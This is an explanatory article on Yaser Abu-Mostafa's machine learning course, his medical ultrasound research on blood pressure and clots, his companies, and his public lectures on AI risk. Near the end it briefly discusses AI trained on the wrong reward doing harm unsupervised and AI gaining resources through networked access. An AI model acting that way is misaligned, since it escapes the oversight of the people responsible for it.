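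The campus students watched the lectures on video and used class time for discussion. In an anonymous survey Abu-Mostafa ran afterwards, they preferred this to ordinary classes, and by a small margin they liked sharing the course with outsiders. He thought the busy forum was the main reason.

Brady, who took the course and wrote about it in *Course Review*, had no mathematics beyond high school when he started in 2012. He gave up about halfway through, tried again later that year with much the same result, and passed on edX in 2013 after taking other courses in statistics and programming. He called it one of the most challenging courses he would ever take, and was impressed that Abu-Mostafa personally answered most forum questions in the original version, typically within an hour. He reported that the pass mark fell to 40% on edX, from what he remembered as 70%. The lectures and homework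 were the same, so the course was just as difficult, but a certificate became easier to get.

The other reviewer, Keller (2013), was better prepared. He wrote in *A Caltech Grad in a Caltech MOOC* that he had a Caltech degree in chemistry and a doctorate. He praised the pacing and said that the homework showed him how shallow his understanding was. The forum had gone quiet by the fourth week, and he guessed that people had left because of the theory. He called it "a great course in a poor medium" because the only help came from typed discussions and an answer key. He was auditing and had never planned to take the final exam, and he ran out of time for the last homework. He would count as a dropout in a completion rate, but he wrote in *The End of My First MOOC Journey* that he felt ready to apply machine learning to problems in his business.

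Keller also came away from the course believing that neural networks were "still used but not very often" and that support vector machines were the state of the art. Of the course's 18 lectures, one covers neural networks and two cover support vector machines and the kernel methods that extend them. This balance was reasonable in spring 2012, but neural networks have since come to dominate the field. The lectures on overfitting and generalisation are much less dated. In *Learning From Data*, Drileba (2025) still considered the course probably the best data science course ever made, and observed that most others had taught techniques that later fell out of use.

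## Medical research and public lectures on AI, 2012 to 2026

After the textbook and the online course, Abu-Mostafa's research moved towards medicine, previously just one of his interests. The Chen Institute's *Yaser Abu Mostafa*, an undated profile from Caltech's neuroscience institute, lists medical image classification alongside financial forecasting, industrial inspection, recommender systems and credit approval. Caltech now gives medical applications of AI as his research interest. His patents show the same shift. In Trea's *Yaser Said Abu-Mostafa*, a patent listing, those from 2018 to 2020 cover general machine learning methods, such as giving some training examples more weight than others, while the three since 2024 are all in medicine or biochemistry.

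Abu-Mostafa uses machine learning in medicine because the human body is too irregular for anyone to write down the rules, which is much the same reason he once gave for using it to recognise trees. But his best-documented medical project, a way of measuring blood pressure, relies mainly on physics.

### Measuring blood pressure with sound

A blood pressure cuff squeezes an artery shut and measures the pressure as blood starts to flow again. It can take only occasional readings of the highest (systolic) and lowest (diastolic) pressure in a heartbeat. Doctors who need a continuous reading put a catheter into the artery, which is accurate but can cause pain, bleeding and infection.

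According to Caltech, the project goes back to about 2014, when the emergency physician Alaina Brinley Rajagopal returned from a medical trip frustrated by the care she could give in remote places. She and Aditya Rajagopal, a senior researcher in Abu-Mostafa's lab, first tried to calculate blood pressure from the speed of the blood. They gave up after years of work because the method could measure how far the pressure rose and fell but not its actual level, so it needed calibration against another device.

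Ordinary ultrasound has the same limitation. It shows an artery widening and narrowing with each heartbeat, but a soft artery at low pressure can look like a stiff one at high pressure. Rajagopal found a solution in a first-year physics problem about plucking a string to find out how tight it is. A tighter string vibrates at a higher frequency, and higher blood pressure tightens the wall of an artery. He developed the idea with Brinley Rajagopal, Abu-Mostafa and Dominic Yurk, one of Abu-Mostafa's doctoral students. Jimenez, Yurk and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Resonance sonomanometry for noninvasive, continuous monitoring of blood pressure*.

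Small speakers on the skin make the artery vibrate at a range of frequencies while an ultrasound probe tracks its walls. The artery's round cross-section flexes into an oval and back, and this movement is strongest at the resonant frequency. The probe also measures the artery's radius and the thickness of its wall. To a first approximation, the pressure is proportional to

ρa²f²,

where a is the radius, f is the resonant frequency and ρ is a density that combines the wall and the fluid around it. If the frequency rises by 10% and the radius stays the same, the pressure has risen by 21%. The formula is just as sensitive to the radius, so a radius measured 5% too large makes the pressure about 10% too high.

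The full formula also requires the stiffness of the artery wall, which differs between people and changes within a heartbeat. Stiffness determines how much the artery widens for a given rise in pressure, so measuring it ordinarily requires knowing the pressure. Earlier researchers used a cuff or a similar device for this step. Jimenez and colleagues instead start with a plausible stiffness, calculate the pressure from it, use that pressure to recalculate the stiffness, and repeat until the two values are consistent. The remaining quantities vary little between people, so the team took them from published data on human tissue.

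### Tests on balloons and people

The team first tried the method on water-filled tubes made from latex balloons, laid in a bath of water and psyllium husk to imitate body tissue. Over 135 scans, at pressures from 60 to 150 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the calculated pressure was on average 1.09 mmHg below the gauge reading, with a standard deviation of 1.98 mmHg. The calculated stiffness of the rubber was within about 5% of the result from a separate stretching test.

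The team made some adjustments to get these very small errors. With the larger of two tube sizes, the results matched the theory only after they added half the wall thickness, 0.14 mm, to every measured radius. They suggested that the strongest echoes had come from the wall's inner surface rather than its middle. That is plausible, but the correction is about 4% of the radius, enough to change the calculated pressure by roughly 9%.

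One of the researchers was the first human subject. The method detected resonance in arteries in the neck, armpit, upper arm and thigh, and gave pressures broadly in line with a cuff's. In October 2022 the team tested the neck arteries of six volunteers, planning ten one-minute recordings for each, with cuff readings before, between and after the recordings. Diastolic pressure did not differ significantly from the cuff's (P = 0.54). Systolic pressure did, as the team had expected, because it is higher in the arm than in the neck.

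The diastolic result is weak evidence of accuracy. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and six people are too few to show how the method performs across different ages and illnesses. The cuff is also an imperfect standard, and the team want to compare against catheters in future. Their prototype was hand-held, and they often lost the signal and had to exclude the data. Jimenez and colleagues write that they designed the study only to show that resonance occurs in human arteries.

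Esperto Medical (2024), the start-up developing the device, made a less cautious claim, announcing accuracy within 2 mmHg both in the laboratory and in people, although the published error of that size was measured in the balloon tubes. Esperto sponsored the study, and all the researchers had a financial or employment interest in the company.

AI's contribution is unclear. Caltech credits it with making the measurement "accurate, robust, and adaptive", but the method in the paper uses no training data. Jimenez and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a program that learns to estimate blood pressure from examples may overfit to the kinds of people in those examples. They used standard techniques to find the resonant frequency and remove noise, and a person marked the artery walls for the software. The newer prototype finds the artery automatically, which would be a natural use of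 machine learning, but Caltech does not explain how.

### Heart failure and blood clots

Machine learning has a clearer role in Abu-Mostafa's work with the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) on the sniff test, in which a patient sniffs while a doctor uses ultrasound to watch the large vein that returns blood to the heart. The vein normally narrows. If it hardly changes, the pressure in the heart's right atrium is probably high, which can indicate heart failure. Abu-Mostafa and Yurk trained a program to estimate this pressure from ultrasound videos, using what Caltech calls the largest annotated data set of its kind. In a comparison with catheter measurements, they found no statistically detectable difference between the program's estimates and those of cardiologists.

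Yurk wants nurses and family doctors to be able to use the program with a portable scanner. In ENGenuity's *Charting the Course for Invention at Caltech*, he said that AI would guide them in taking the scan, then interpret it and warn of possible problems. These scans could differ from the hospital videos in the patients and the skill of the person holding the probe. The guarantees Abu-Mostafa teaches in his course assume that new cases come from the same population as the sample, so good results on those videos may not carry over. Yurk called use on new patients in the clinic "the real test" and was starting a clinical trial when he gave the interview.

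He also described the secrecy that patents require. Public disclosure can make an invention ineligible for a patent, so he had to keep even his parents out of his doctoral defense. Because a competitor can get around a patent on an algorithm with a small change, he thought it important to keep the code a trade secret.

Abu-Mostafa hopes to predict strokes by using another ultrasound invention to find tiny clots in the blood. The method in his patent application, *Ultrasound Detection of Clots in the Bloodstream* (2023), uses the Doppler effect, in which sound that bounces off a moving object returns at a different frequency. The size of the change depends on the object's speed, so a clot that travels faster or slower than the surrounding blood should stand out briefly as it passes the probe. Clots also tend to cluster and to occupy certain positions in the vessel, which may help distinguish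 them from noise.

No formula gives the exact signal a clot will produce. Abu-Mostafa therefore proposes to train a neural network on recordings from controlled experiments, where researchers know the size and number of the particles. He writes that the method could detect clots about 90 microns across, roughly the width of a human hair.

Abu-Mostafa bases his argument on the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. He writes that particles move at a different speed from the fluid when this number is above 1, and for blood it is about 2,000. But that figure is for the whole vessel, and he notes that the flow around each particle has its own Reynolds number, which also affects the difference in speed. A common estimate of the particle's number multiplies the vessel's number by the square of the ratio of the particle's width to the vessel's. For a 90-micron clot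 in an artery 6 mm wide, this gives 2,000 × 0.015², or 0.45, which is below the threshold. For a clot half a millimetre wide, it gives about 14. The smallest clots may therefore be very hard to detect, though only experiments can show how hard.

The US patent office granted the patent in February 2025, but a patent does not show how well a method works. An undated Caltech page describes the project as "in the early phase". The newer list of his projects omits that phrase but still describes stroke prediction as a future result.

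### Companies and advisory roles

Abu-Mostafa told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that nothing in his life is more enjoyable than taking an idea from vagueness to a product, though "chocolate is a close second." According to his Caltech page, he co-founded Esperto Medical, chairs Machine Learning Consultants LLC, serves on several unnamed scientific advisory boards, and previously consulted for Citibank.

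Esperto has not yet turned its prototype into a finished product. MTEC's *Esperto Medical*, an undated company profile, describes studies in people, including children, and plans for use in hospitals. The company has raised a first major round of investment, according to Pulse 2.0's *Esperto Medical*. Abu-Mostafa is a co-founder but may not have a job there now, and his Caltech page mentions no other position at the company.

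Paraconic Technologies, an investment research firm with offices in London and New York, lists Abu-Mostafa as chairman and a founding partner. Its board includes Alexander James, with whom he wrote the paper on detecting recessions, and the firm sells similar signals about the state of the economy. Abu-Mostafa was its chairman at some point, but it is unclear whether he still is, because the firm's page is undated and his own page lists the other two companies but not Paraconic.

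### Explaining AI to the public

Abu-Mostafa planned to speak to the public about AI before ChatGPT made the subject widely popular. Bay Area Science's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) advertised his talk, "Artificial Intelligence: the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", as a free Caltech livestream on 9 February 2022. The talk was to cover the science since the 1980s and both the positive and negative hype around AI. The announcement's main example of success was that AI could beat people at some of their own games.

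OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and on 24 May 2023 Abu-Mostafa gave a lecture with the same title in Caltech's Beckman Auditorium. It closed the hundredth-anniversary season of the Watson Lectures, a free public science series that Caltech began in 1922, and was the most watched lecture of that season, according to his Caltech page. He told Caltech beforehand that he wanted people to understand "what we are afraid of" and "what we are unjustifiably afraid of". He described AI as a collaborator that takes over boring, routine tasks that need some intelligence. His own heart project is more ambitious, since it would provide readings that normally require a visit to a cardiologist.

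Caltech later adapted the lecture into a question-and-answer page, which gives the fullest account of his views on risk. He thought people who misuse AI, for example for autonomous weapons, surveillance or misinformation, were a more immediate danger than AI systems that turn against their makers. He told the audience that AI "learns what you teach it, period" and has no intentions, good or bad (Caltech).

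This is a reasonable account of where a program's behaviour comes from, but it is weaker as reassurance, because much of his own course is about programs that learn things nobody meant to teach them. The trading system in his textbook lost money without having any wish to. A program with no desires can still do harm if its training has rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the harm could be greater if the program can act without supervision.

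He also argued that AI systems depend on people for data, computers and maintenance, and cannot get these by themselves. Whether a system can do so depends on what people connect it to. A program that can run commands on a networked computer or spend money can obtain some resources without a person approving each step, though far less than it would need to maintain itself.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. While the idea was still in the news, Abu-Mostafa argued against a moratorium on the grounds that "the good guys will abide by it and the bad guys will not", which would give the latter a head start. He preferred open international research, and compared it to LIGO, the collaboration that first detected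 gravitational waves.

This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but the letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Few organisations could afford to train such systems in 2023, so governments would have had few to watch. Enforcement across borders is harder, because a country that stopped its own companies would have to trust or monitor its rivals.

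Other leading researchers were divided. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the pause. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, signed the letter. Bengio has continued to warn publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI.

Abu-Mostafa proposed that legislators make the use of AI in a crime an aggravating circumstance, like carrying a gun during a robbery. Courts could then impose heavier sentences without waiting for lawmakers to write a new offence for every kind of AI-assisted crime. He meant this as a temporary measure until more specific laws were ready.

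The comparison with guns works best when AI makes a crime more harmful, as when a fraudster clones voices to deceive thousands of people, and less well when someone uses AI to correct the spelling in a single fraudulent letter. As more people use AI for everyday tasks, a rule covering any use of it would apply to a large share of crimes and no longer single out the worst. A legislature could limit the heavier penalty to cases in which AI increased the harm or helped the criminal avoid detection, but prosecutors would then have to prove that it did. The proposal also depends on catching the offender, which is difficult when the crime crosses borders.

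In July 2024 Abu-Mostafa discussed AI with the writer and podcaster Emmanuel Daniel. In *Machine learning expert Yaser Abu-Mostafa is really excited about decoding the DNA*, Daniel (2024) summarised his view that AI was a simulation of intelligence and still fell short of human intelligence. Abu-Mostafa was much more optimistic about medicine, and said he would not be surprised if AI solved "all the mysteries about DNA". The two views are compatible, since a program could find patterns in DNA that no biologist has noticed, even if it does not think as a biologist does.

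In February 2026 a blogger, subsid, posted *AI*, a set of notes on his lecture that includes the same views about misuse and criminal penalties and adds job losses to his list of concerns. Abu-Mostafa does not appear to have commented publicly on that year's events in AI, so his known views on the risks date from 2023 and 2024.
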